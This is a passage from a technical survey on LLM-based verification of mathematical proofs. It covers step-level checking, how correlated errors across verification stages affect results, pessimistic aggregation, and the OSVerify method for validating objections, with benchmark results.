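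- **Local context** contains assumptions and results from the proof itself, as long as they still apply at that point.
- **Outside knowledge** contains non-trivial results from the literature.
- **Background theory** contains routine facts and operations, such as arithmetic.

One step in the usual proof that √2 is irrational goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". Checking it requires only the local context (a is an integer and a² is even) and the outside knowledge that an integer with an even square is itself even. A later step substitutes a = 2k into 2b² = a², which requires only the local context and arithmetic.

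Each step starts as "open". The agent may mark it "verified" only if the longer derivation is complete and every piece of outside knowledge has a proof or a precise source. It may mark a step "flawed" only if it can state a specific error, which it must then confirm. It can split a step that is too large. The agent accepts the proof once it has verified every step. It rejects the proof after confirming a flaw, or after five attempts in a row without progress, so a rejection may just mean that the agent couldn't complete the check.

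Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from First Proof's first round, using GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a verifier also had to locate an error. The figures are averages over three trials:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, with strict instructions | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
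| Sentence by sentence, without sorting the support | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Checking the whole proof at once missed about two of the ten invalid proofs. The step-level agent rejected all ten but failed to verify three valid ones. The sentence-by-sentence version made the same total number of errors, missing one invalid proof and failing to verify two valid ones. The evidence that sorting the support helps is therefore only one more invalid proof rejected, with one more valid proof left unverified. The step-level agent may still be the better choice when accepting an invalid proof is the more serious mistake.

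The other three methods repeatedly accepted an invalid proof from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. The proof concerns a covering, a map in which every point of one space has the same number of points, k, above it in another. One step relies on the claim that a version of the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, is always k times as large for the upper space. This holds for finite spaces but can fail for infinite ones like those in the proof. When the verifying agent sorts the support for this step, it classifies the claim as outside knowledge that needs a source or a proof.

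Sun then ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of this proof. It rejected the proof nine times, leaving the step open or marking it flawed, and once accepted the step without examining it carefully. In some of the rejections, the agent objected that the claim contradicted earlier statements, which is a poor reason because the argument was a proof by contradiction. Requiring a verifier to locate an error doesn't exclude such cases, because it can point to the flawed step but give a bad reason for rejecting it.

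Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when told only to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that its developers may have trained it on public discussions of First Proof, but the wording of the instruction may also have helped. The result makes it hard to conclude from these 21 proofs that a verifier needs step-level elaboration.

The later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is titled *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*. Its abstract puts more emphasis on writing out the steps and controlling outside sources. Its wording about the ablation is also more cautious. The ablation now "suggests" that these measures are indispensable, whereas the June abstract used "demonstrates" when describing the agent's constraints. "Indispensable" is still too strong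 for the June results, in which the simpler sentence-by-sentence method found errors in nine of the ten invalid proofs.

### When a part loses its context

The main objection to checking a proof in parts is that a valid step can look wrong on its own. The proof may have defined a variable three pages earlier, or made an assumption that applies to the whole section. A verifier without this context will report a gap that doesn't exist.

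The results for premise tracing support the objection. On competition solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 96.2% of the steps correctly when it was given all the earlier steps, but only 77.9% when it was given just the premises. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. The poor result for isolated steps on Hard2Verify also supports the objection, although some of those steps count as incorrect only because of an earlier mistake, which a verifier can't detect from the step alone.

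Barkallah and colleagues answer the objection by having each module inherit its premises. The scope forest supplies the assumptions that apply to the module, and the dependency graph supplies the results the module uses. This works only if the translation records both correctly. If it leaves out an assumption, the block verifier may object to a valid step. The calibrator can then look for the missing assumption in the original proof. In the First Proof test, it could dismiss an objection only by quoting the passage that supplied what was missing. The version without a review did worse than a single call, which suggests that inherited premises don't prevent enough false objections on their own.

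Another option is to give the verifier the surrounding text but have it check only one part. This avoids the problem of choosing premises, but the input again grows with the proof, and a misleading argument elsewhere in the text can influence the verdict. It also doesn't reliably prevent false rejections. When Fang and colleagues checked olympiad solutions paragraph by paragraph with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error rose from 30.9% to 57.0%. But the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 90.0% to 64.6%, even though its input included all the earlier paragraphs. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, however, acceptance of correct solutions rose from 46.0% to 74.9%.

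Checking a proof in parts can cause false rejections even when no context is lost, because every additional check is another chance to make a mistake. If a verifier wrongly objects to 2% of valid paragraphs, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18% of valid ten-paragraph solutions.

Sometimes a proof relies on a premise it never states, so showing the verifier more of the proof doesn't help. The three valid proofs that Sun's agent couldn't verify relied on conventions that specialists don't write down. Two of them answered a problem about a positive semidefinite matrix, which can have zeros on its diagonal. The proofs divided by the diagonal entries because specialists assume these are positive in such problems. The third assumed that a certain group was linear (that matrices can represent it), which is standard in that field but not true of such groups in general. The agent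 verified this proof when Sun stated the linearity assumption and provided a sketch of the reference solution.

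## How should the verdicts of several stages be combined?

Each extra check catches some invalid solutions and wrongly rejects some valid ones. A verifier with several stages therefore needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one. The best rule depends on what the verdict is for and how often the stages make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose one stage misses 30% of invalid solutions, another misses 40%, and a solution must pass both. If the misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of invalid solutions pass both stages. But if the second stage misses everything that the first one misses, 30% pass both, the same as with the first stage alone.

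Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of invalid solutions that both stages accept is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is the overlap if the stages were independent. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap when the stages tend to miss the same solutions. In the example, the two square roots multiply to about 0.22, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the share that both stages miss from 12% to about 19%. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller miss rate, here 30%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

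Requiring a solution to pass every stage increases false rejections. If five stages each wrongly reject 5% of valid solutions, and do so independently, only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of valid solutions pass all five, and the other 23% are wrongly rejected. That share would be just 5% if all the stages rejected the same valid solutions, and 25% if no two stages rejected the same one.

Given 1,000 candidates, 50 of them valid, the two stages in the example would let through 114 invalid solutions if their misses are independent and 285 if their misses overlap completely.

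If a system keeps writing new solutions until one passes, every wrong draft is another chance for a false acceptance. If each wrong draft has a 12% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of five passes is 47%.

### Why later checks add less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens when a solution must pass many similar checks. Some invalid solutions are easier to catch than others. Suppose that half of them have a 50% chance of passing any one check and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 30%, so if the checks were independent, 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, would pass all five. In fact about 1.6% pass, because nearly all the solutions that get through come from the half that is harder to catch.

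In Han's main example, half of all solutions are valid, every valid one passes, and each check accepts 30% of the invalid ones, with a correlation of 0.3 between checks. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted solutions are wrong, 20 times as many as if the checks were independent. Some errors may also get past every check of the same kind. If 10% of invalid solutions always pass, about 9% of the accepted solutions will be wrong however many checks there are.

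Extra checks can even lower the share of accepted solutions that are valid. In Han's second example, valid solutions can fail too, and their average acceptance rate is 67%. The valid share of accepted solutions rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. By that point, the surviving invalid solutions pass almost every time, while many of the valid ones still fail occasionally.

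Han tested the theory only on simulated verdicts, but it can also be tested on real ones. Two verdicts on each of a model's own wrong solutions are enough to estimate the correlation. Finding a complete blind spot, where errors always pass, takes many more. With five verdicts per solution, such errors looked almost the same as errors that pass 97% of the time, but with 50 the two were distinguishable.

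### Which rule suits which use

| Rule | Result | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | A number | Ranking candidates |
| Majority or threshold vote | Accepts if enough checks accept | Acceptance, when noisy checks ask much the same question |
| Require every pass | Accepts only if all checks accept | Acceptance, when a false acceptance is costly |
| Reject on any objection | Rejects, with reasons | Revision |
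| Run cheap checks first and stop at the first failure | Same verdict as requiring every pass | Filtering many candidates |

Ranking requires a score because a yes or no can't distinguish good candidates from better ones. Agentic Verifier, for example, averages its forward and backward scores to choose among solutions, but stops revising only when both verdicts are positive.

Voting works poorly when the stages check different things. Solution B to √(x + 3) = x − 3 only shows that 6 works, so it passes three of the five checks (the answer key, the step-by-step reading and the substitution). A majority vote would accept it, even though the completeness check correctly finds no argument that 6 is the only solution.

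If each check returns only pass or fail, requiring every check to pass is the same as rejecting a solution only when at least one check fails. The two rules differ when a check can also return "uncertain", which blocks a solution under the first rule but not under the second.

Many systems count a check that crashes or returns no answer as a rejection, which programmers call failing closed. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of automated proof search, traces a verifier failure to this practice combined with a requirement that all verifiers agree. If 1% of calls fail this way, a verifier that requires twelve passes will reject about 11% of valid solutions because of these failures alone.

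In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) treat several of these rules as thresholds on the share of checks that reject. Pessimistic aggregation rejects a solution if any check rejects it, an optimistic rule rejects only if every check does, and a majority vote lies in between. Moving the threshold trades false acceptances for false rejections, but doesn't make the checks better at telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

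The order of the stages affects the compute used but not the verdict, as long as each stage does the same work in either position. Suppose stage 1 uses c₁ units of compute per solution and rejects a share r₁ of all solutions, and stage 2 uses c₂ and rejects a share r₂. The average compute per solution is c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ if stage 1 runs first and c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁ if stage 2 does. Stage 1 should therefore go first if c₁/r₁ is less than c₂/r₂, whether or not the stages make the same mistakes. For example, if substitution uses 1 unit and rejects 30%, while step-by-step reading uses 10 and rejects 60%, the average is 8 units with substitution first and 10.4 with the reading first. QED's order, with the step check last, follows the same logic.

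In AGPV's ablation, stopping at the first error used less compute and was slightly more accurate, even though it gives the solver only one objection to work on, which could mean more rounds of revision.

### Pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues studied the rule of rejecting on any objection in three forms:

- **Simple:** the verifier reads the whole proof several times in parallel.
- **Vertical:** the verifier splits the proof into short pieces and checks each in a separate call, which also shows the problem and the full proof.
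- **Progressive:** the verifier first checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

The usual progressive setting had three rounds, so a proof could get up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. The verifier didn't split pieces below a minimum size.

A majority vote barely improved on a single reading, however many readings it used, while the simple pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any reading objects, kept improving. This is likely because a verifier often notices an error in only a minority of its readings. If each reading has an independent 30% chance of finding the error, a majority of eleven readings will object only 8% of the time, but at least one will object 98% of the time. However, if each reading also has an independent 3% chance of wrongly objecting to a valid proof, the pessimistic rule will reject 28% of valid proofs after eleven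 readings.

Huang and colleagues used three datasets: Hard2Verify, 300 of the 1,000 graded olympiad solutions in IMO-Bench, and a set they built themselves. For the last, they collected 1,054 problems from university competitions and doctoral qualifying exams, then had strong models write proofs and GPT-5 label the proofs. Scores on this set measure agreement with GPT-5, so they are useful only for comparing weaker models.

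On all 1,000 olympiad solutions, progressive verification raised the share of invalid solutions that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of valid solutions it accepted from 92% to 85%. The costs below are for the olympiad solutions, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two shares.

| Model and method | Score | Tokens per solution | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
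| GPT-5-mini, single call | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 whole readings | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, single call | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 whole readings | 0.77 | 40,666 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

The token counts give input tokens less weight because input tokens are cheaper. With GPT-5-mini, progressive verification used only 2.4 times as many weighted tokens as a single call, since most proofs with obvious errors never reached the later rounds. Across a range of budgets, it also did better than reading the whole proof repeatedly with the same number of tokens, or making a single call with more reasoning.

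The fall in accepted valid solutions is partly due to labelling errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed the labels and found that in ten of GPT-5-mini's 20 supposed false rejections, the model had identified a critical error that the human graders had missed. Only four of the 20 were groundless. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's supposed false rejections were groundless, so the pessimistic rule suits a strong verifier much better than a weak one. The review covered only rejections, so it doesn't measure label errors among accepted solutions.

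Huang and colleagues also put the verifier in a revision loop. Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and people marked its final proofs out of 42. It scored 13 without a verifier, 17 with twelve whole readings per draft and 22 with progressive verification. The progressive run used 985,000 tokens, compared with 1.31 million for the whole readings. Four of the five points that progressive verification gained over whole readings came from a single problem, so the result is weak evidence that it leads to better proofs. Progressive verification was again more efficient in three trials on twelve harder competition problems with known answers, although the loop sometimes made correct solutions wrong.

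### Repeating a check or changing the question

Repeated readings help when a verifier is able to find an error but doesn't find it every time. The gain from reading the whole proof twelve times suggests that many missed errors in competition proofs are like this. GPT-5.5's misses on the First Proof solutions seem to be different, because the share of errors it found barely rose with more readings.

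Asking the same model different questions might uncover some of these errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two common reasons why small models accept flawed olympiad proofs. The model either repeats the faulty reasoning and agrees with it, or fills in a missing argument without reporting the gap. One of the paper's prompts makes use of the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed a real repair.

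A coding agent searched for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120B to the known errors in 140 flawed proofs. Twelve prompts together found the errors in all but three proofs, while the strictest prompt alone found them in 108. The agent tuned the prompts on these same proofs, so they would probably do worse on new ones. Rejecting a proof whenever the model objects under any of these prompts would be too harsh, since single prompts led it to reject up to 37% of valid proofs.

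For actual verification, Naik and colleagues therefore used a threshold. They ran a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accepted it. On one set of olympiad proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model also gave the same verdict in all three repeated trials on 92% of proofs, up from 77%.

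Running the best ordinary prompt twelve times did worse than the mixed set, even though Naik and colleagues chose the repeated prompt's voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging all the specialised instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary single call. These results are some evidence that asking separate questions helps more than extra calls alone, which the earlier experiments with error lists couldn't show. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the coding agent had optimised the mixed set, partly on proofs from one of the test datasets, and the repeated prompt had no such tuning.

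Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, applied the idea to ranking. They built 20 verifiers by giving two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, different things to check and ways of checking them. For each subject, they kept the subset that worked best on separate practice questions. The system then chose whichever of 16 candidates had the most approvals. On 300 competition problems, this method beat both a trained scoring model and a majority vote among the answers for six of eight solvers. It lost to both for GPT-4o, scoring 76.3% against 80.7% and 77.3%.

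Lifshitz and colleagues also compared the mixed verifiers with the best single verifier repeated the same number of times, though not on mathematics. On 300 general-knowledge questions, the mixed set led by 0.4 to 2.3 points for all four solvers. On 100 science questions, it ranged from 8 points ahead to 6 behind. The gains are small, and one of their examples suggests a reason. A verifier that checks unit conversions approves a wrong solution because the problem has no units, so its approval isn't evidence that the solution is right.

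### Do different models miss different errors?

Models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public test questions and found that pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. Accurate models and models with shared characteristics agreed more. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The study did not test models on checking solutions.

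Gorbett and colleagues studied a setting closer to verification, where two models judge the same true or false claims. They used simple classifiers called probes to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

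The formula for two stages shows why diversity helped so little. For two verifiers that each miss 30% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared misses from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both miss rates to 25% reduces the shared misses to 13.0%. A more accurate second verifier can therefore reduce shared misses more than one from a different company.

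Larger panels run into the same difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel.

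Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. Proofs are less ambiguous, so the correlation between mathematical verifiers may be lower.

Weighting the votes didn't solve the problem for Kohli, and it made results worse in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026). A trained model that combined nine verifiers' outputs reached 52.3% in that paper, while the best single verifier reached 59.3%, because the weak verifiers diluted the strong one's signal. Simple combinations of similar verifiers did better, but gained only one to three points.

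For proofs, there is only indirect evidence that verifiers make the same mistakes. Kong and colleagues found that, for each of two verifiers, reasoning and structural errors accounted for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs it accepted. One of the verifiers, GPT-5.5, rarely makes such errors in its own proofs. The two verifiers have similar weaknesses, but this doesn't establish that they accept the same invalid proofs.

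### What a fair comparison needs

An added stage should be compared with other uses of the same number of tokens, such as repeating the best existing stage or writing more solutions. Lifshitz and colleagues found that their verifiers did worse than simpler methods on a small total budget because each candidate needed many checks. Their method overtook the others on larger budgets and reached 69% with 256 candidates, when the others had levelled off at about 61%.

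The money spent on running several stages could instead go toward a single better model. When Petrov and colleagues compared their two-part filter with GPT-5.4 alone, GPT-5.4 was usually right where the two disagreed. They kept the filter because running GPT-5.4 on the full benchmark would have cost about $4,800, while the filter's weaker model ran on their own machines in under an hour.

Methods should also be compared at the same false rejection rate, since any verifier can catch more errors by rejecting more. Nie and colleagues do this, and separately compare methods at equal token budgets.

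Finally, a study should report each stage's miss rate and the number of invalid solutions that all the stages miss. Miss rates of 30% and 40% fit anything from no shared misses to 300 in every 1,000 invalid solutions. With three or more stages, the overlap of each pair isn't enough either. Suppose there are four invalid solutions, W, X, Y and Z:

| | Stage 1 misses | Stage 2 misses | Stage 3 misses | All three miss |
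|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | W, X | W, Y | W, Z | W |
| Second case | W, X | W, Y | X, Y | None |

In both cases, each stage misses half of the invalid solutions, and any two stages miss exactly one of the same solutions. But one in four invalid solutions passes all three stages in the first case, while none does in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. Estimates from the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Some of these failures could be due to mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model appear wrong at once.

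Measuring how often two stages miss the same error takes more labelled errors than many tests have. In the example with miss rates of 30% and 40%, independent stages would both miss about three of the 24 errors in the First Proof test, and stages with a correlation of 0.3 would both miss four or five. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take about 200 invalid solutions.

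## How are a verifier's objections themselves checked?

Pessimistic aggregation catches more errors than a single reading, but one false objection is enough to reject a valid proof. An objection check is a later stage that tests whether a single objection identifies a real error serious enough to invalidate the solution.

The calibrator in Pseudo-Formalization checks the verifier's objections. Sun's step-level agent has to confirm a flaw before it rejects a proof. Shao and colleagues use a similar check, called meta-verification, in training.

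### Why a thorough search produces false objections

A valid solution to √(x + 3) = x − 3 squares both sides, gets x = 1 and x = 6, and rules out x = 1 because it makes the right side negative.

A model told to list every error might object that squaring can lose solutions, which is false because squaring can only add them. It might also object, correctly, that nobody substituted 6 into the original equation, but any reader can do that in one line. A valid solution has no serious errors, so extra calls can only add false or trivial objections.

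Nie and colleagues measured how often verifiers reject correct solutions. On average, a single call to gpt-oss-120B wrongly rejected more than 10% of official solutions to Putnam problems. When one objection in 16 calls was enough to reject a solution, both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected at least 10% of correct solutions, on Putnam and First Proof problems alike. In a separate set of 100 official Putnam solutions, gpt-oss-120B rejected at least two solutions all 16 times it checked them.

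Judging an objection should be easier than finding an error. A model needs only one fact about squaring to reject the objection about squaring, but to find the error in a flawed solution it has to go through every line and consider how each could fail. An objection may also come with evidence that is easy to test, such as a counterexample.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising AI-written argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent. He can test the specific claim in an objection, but he still has to read the whole proof if the models find no errors.

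### Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline

An early design with an optional objection check came from Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it, and a verifier then produces a "bug report" that sorts the problems into two kinds:

- A **critical error** breaks the argument. One example is to infer from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0.
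- A **justification gap** is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete.

After finding a critical error, the verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts, such as another case. After finding a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. Its report can therefore cover more than the first fault. The verifier's instructions also forbid it to fill gaps itself, a behavior that Naik and colleagues later identified as a common reason for false acceptances.

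An optional stage then reviews the report and deletes mistaken objections. The solver revises the solution using the remaining objections. If it rejects one, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage more clearly. The cycle repeats until the solution passes five verifier runs or the verifier keeps finding critical errors or major gaps. A false objection does less harm here than in a filter, because it sends a valid solution back for revision instead of discarding it.

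The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. When each model instead chose the best of its own 32 solutions, the scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. This comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, since the pipeline also gave the solver more reasoning and repeated revisions.

Luong and colleagues had experts grade the pipeline's solutions to other olympiad-style problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. The pipeline raised the model's score from 55.2% to 69.5% on 30 basic problems and from 17.6% to 24.8% on 30 advanced ones. The gain on the advanced problems was 15 points out of 210, of which 13 came from the 12 problems based on recent competitions and only two from the 18 newly written ones.

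Huang and Yang had the impression that the verifier rarely missed critical errors, and that the errors it labeled critical almost always needed some revision. They also found that some of the gaps it reported were too trivial to count. They didn't measure the verifier's error rates or test the pipeline without the review of the bug report.

### How OSVerify works

OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is designed around checking the verifier's objections. It aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the false rejection rate below a fixed limit. Nie and colleagues call this one-sided verification. They limit false rejections because valid solutions to hard problems are rare, and discarding one may lose a discovery.

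The system has four steps:

1. **Splitting.** A model cuts the solution into two consecutive parts, then cuts each part again. It stops at a set depth, or when a part is too small to be worth cutting. With the usual depth of two, this gives at most seven pieces: the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts.
2. **Proposal.** A separate call examines each piece for errors. It receives the problem, the whole solution and the piece to focus on. For each objection, it must quote the passage, explain why the claim fails and trace the effect on the result.
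3. **Validation.** Another call receives the problem, the whole solution, the piece and one objection. It labels the objection "not real", "minor" or "substantial". The system normally repeats this 16 times for each objection.
4. **Scoring.** An objection's score is the share of its validations that say "substantial". The solution's score is the highest score of any objection, or zero if there are none. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

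Every proposal and validation call includes the whole solution, so no part loses its context. Splitting the solution can still mislead the proposer, because any piece taken alone leaves part of the problem unsolved. The proposer may therefore object that the solution is incomplete only in the call that examines it as a whole.

The proposer is instructed to "err toward flagging" when an essential step clearly lacks a justification, whereas the validator is instructed that "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL". The validator must confirm that the solution really makes the disputed claim, that any counterexample satisfies all the assumptions, and that a supposedly missing argument doesn't appear elsewhere in the solution.

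In the valid solution above, suppose the objection about squaring is judged substantial in one of 16 validations, and the objection about the missing substitution of 6 in four. The solution's score is the larger share, 4/16. A verifier might object to Solution A, which answers {1, 6}, because x = 1 makes the two sides 2 and −2. If this objection is judged substantial in all 16 validations, Solution A's score is 1, and any threshold between 4/16 and 1 gives the right verdict on both solutions.

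The maximum rule makes sense because a single real error invalidates a proof. But, as with pessimistic aggregation, every false objection adds a chance of rejecting a valid solution.

What counts as substantial depends on the standard of proof. For Hard2Verify, the validator's instructions require a rigorous olympiad solution. For First Proof, they allow an expert's sketch, so an unproved lemma can be a minor gap even if it is hard to prove, provided the solution states it and the route to it is coherent. The same gap could therefore lead to rejection on Hard2Verify but acceptance on First Proof. Within each test, all the methods that Nie and colleagues compared used the same standard.

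### Judging objections compared with judging solutions

To test whether objections are easier to judge than whole solutions, Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B vote 15 times on each First Proof solution and each proposed objection. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen invalid item gets more negative votes than a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The score was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for objections.

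This supports the idea behind OSVerify, but the two tasks differ in more than size. Some proposed objections may be obviously wrong, which would make a high score easier to reach. People labelled the solutions, while GPT-6 Astra labelled the objections. The score for objections also doesn't count errors that the proposer never found. When false rejections were limited to 5%, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120B still accepted 42% of the invalid First Proof solutions.

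### Results at 5% false rejection

Nie and colleagues used three sets of solutions. Putnam100 has 50 official solutions and 58 flawed ones written by models. Hard2Verify has 37 valid solutions and 163 invalid ones, after the researchers relabelled five as invalid. The third set has 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 35 of them valid.

The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. "Voting" means collecting 16 separate verdicts on the whole solution and rejecting it if the number of rejections reaches a threshold.

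| Verifier | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Nie and colleagues chose weak models for these tests to imitate research problems beyond the verifier's own ability, because the strongest models might simply solve the test problems. The results therefore don't show how much OSVerify would add to a leading model. On Hard2Verify, the gain with GPT-5-mini was already only 2.8 points.

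The 5% limit is also coarse because there are so few valid solutions. It allows two false rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets. When the limit was zero, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120B could not reject anything on Putnam100, because at least one official solution always received an objection that was judged substantial in all 16 validations.

Training the validator on 1,687 labelled objections removed that problem. It then rejected 85.8% of the invalid Putnam100 solutions and none of the valid ones. But the valid solutions in this set are official and the invalid ones are model-written, so a validator could partly rely on differences in style. The training may have encouraged this, since 774 of its 903 examples of unfounded or minor objections came from Putnam problems. At the 5% limit, training added only 4.3 points on First Proof and lost 1.5 on Hard2Verify. The 89.6% on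 Putnam100 is probably the result least likely to carry over to new material.

On Hard2Verify, the limiting factor was the search for errors. For about 15% of invalid solutions, the proposer raised no objection that the validator would confirm, and a better validator can't help with those. Nie and colleagues also used Pseudo-Formalization to find errors and OSVerify's validator to check them. This combination rejected 94.4% of invalid solutions at the 5% limit, compared with 89.6% for Pseudo-Formalization with voting. Careful search and careful validation therefore each seem to help.

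### Thresholds, votes and tokens

The figures in the table use the best threshold for each method on the evaluation set. Someone with new candidates can't choose a threshold this way, because they don't know which candidates are valid.

Nie and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Putnam100, with thresholds set on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. To keep false rejections below 5%, they rejected only solutions that scored above the second-highest of those 100 scores. This threshold is too low only if at most one of the 100 scores is in the top 5% of scores for valid solutions in general. The chance of that is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 3.7%. Using the third-highest score would have raised the chance above the 10% they were willing to accept.

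For OSVerify, this meant rejecting a solution only if some objection was labeled "substantial" in all 16 of its validations. It rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because the 99th lowest score was already 16 out of 16. With a 10% limit, OSVerify rejected 47 invalid solutions and voting rejected 17.

The advantage on Putnam problems doesn't depend on choosing the threshold afterwards. It is harder to calibrate a threshold for research problems, since there may be few valid solutions of the same kind, and a threshold from competition problems may not transfer.

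Extra votes on whole solutions didn't close the gap. With gpt-oss-120B and a 5% limit, the share of invalid Putnam100 solutions rejected was 41.4% with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. (The table's 38.4% is an average over many samples of 16 votes.) On First Proof, the share stayed at 35.6%. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't change that rate. If the model rejects some valid solutions as often as invalid ones, adding votes won't separate them.

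OSVerify also outperformed voting when both used the same number of tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 solution, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2% and the version with the trained validator 94.8%. The comparison favours OSVerify somewhat, because Nie and colleagues picked its best combination of splitting depth and number of validations at each token budget, while voting had only the number of votes to adjust. Voting also repeated a single prompt, although Naik and colleagues found that a mixed set of prompts did better than repeating one.

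On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used roughly 187,000 tokens per solution with gpt-oss-120B. Validating an average of 3.4 objections took about half of them. Deciding where to split the solution took 52,000 tokens, more than the 44,000 used to look for errors, so a more efficient way of splitting could use far fewer tokens.

### How many candidates an expert must read

The reason for rejecting more invalid solutions is to save experts' time, and Nie and colleagues give a formula for the saving. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, F the false rejection rate, and R the share of invalid solutions that the verifier rejects. A share p(1 − F) of all candidates are valid and pass, and a share (1 − p)(1 − R) are invalid and pass. For each valid candidate that reaches them, experts therefore read

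1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

candidates in total.

Suppose that 5% of candidates are valid and that the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those. The formula simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − R). With gpt-oss-120B's results on Putnam100, experts read 1 + 20 × 0.616, or about 13.3, candidates per valid one under voting. Under OSVerify, they read 1 + 20 × 0.296, or about 6.9. The First Proof results give a smaller saving:

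| Method | Putnam100 rates | First Proof rates |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 20 | 20 |
| Voting | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 3.1 | 8.5 |

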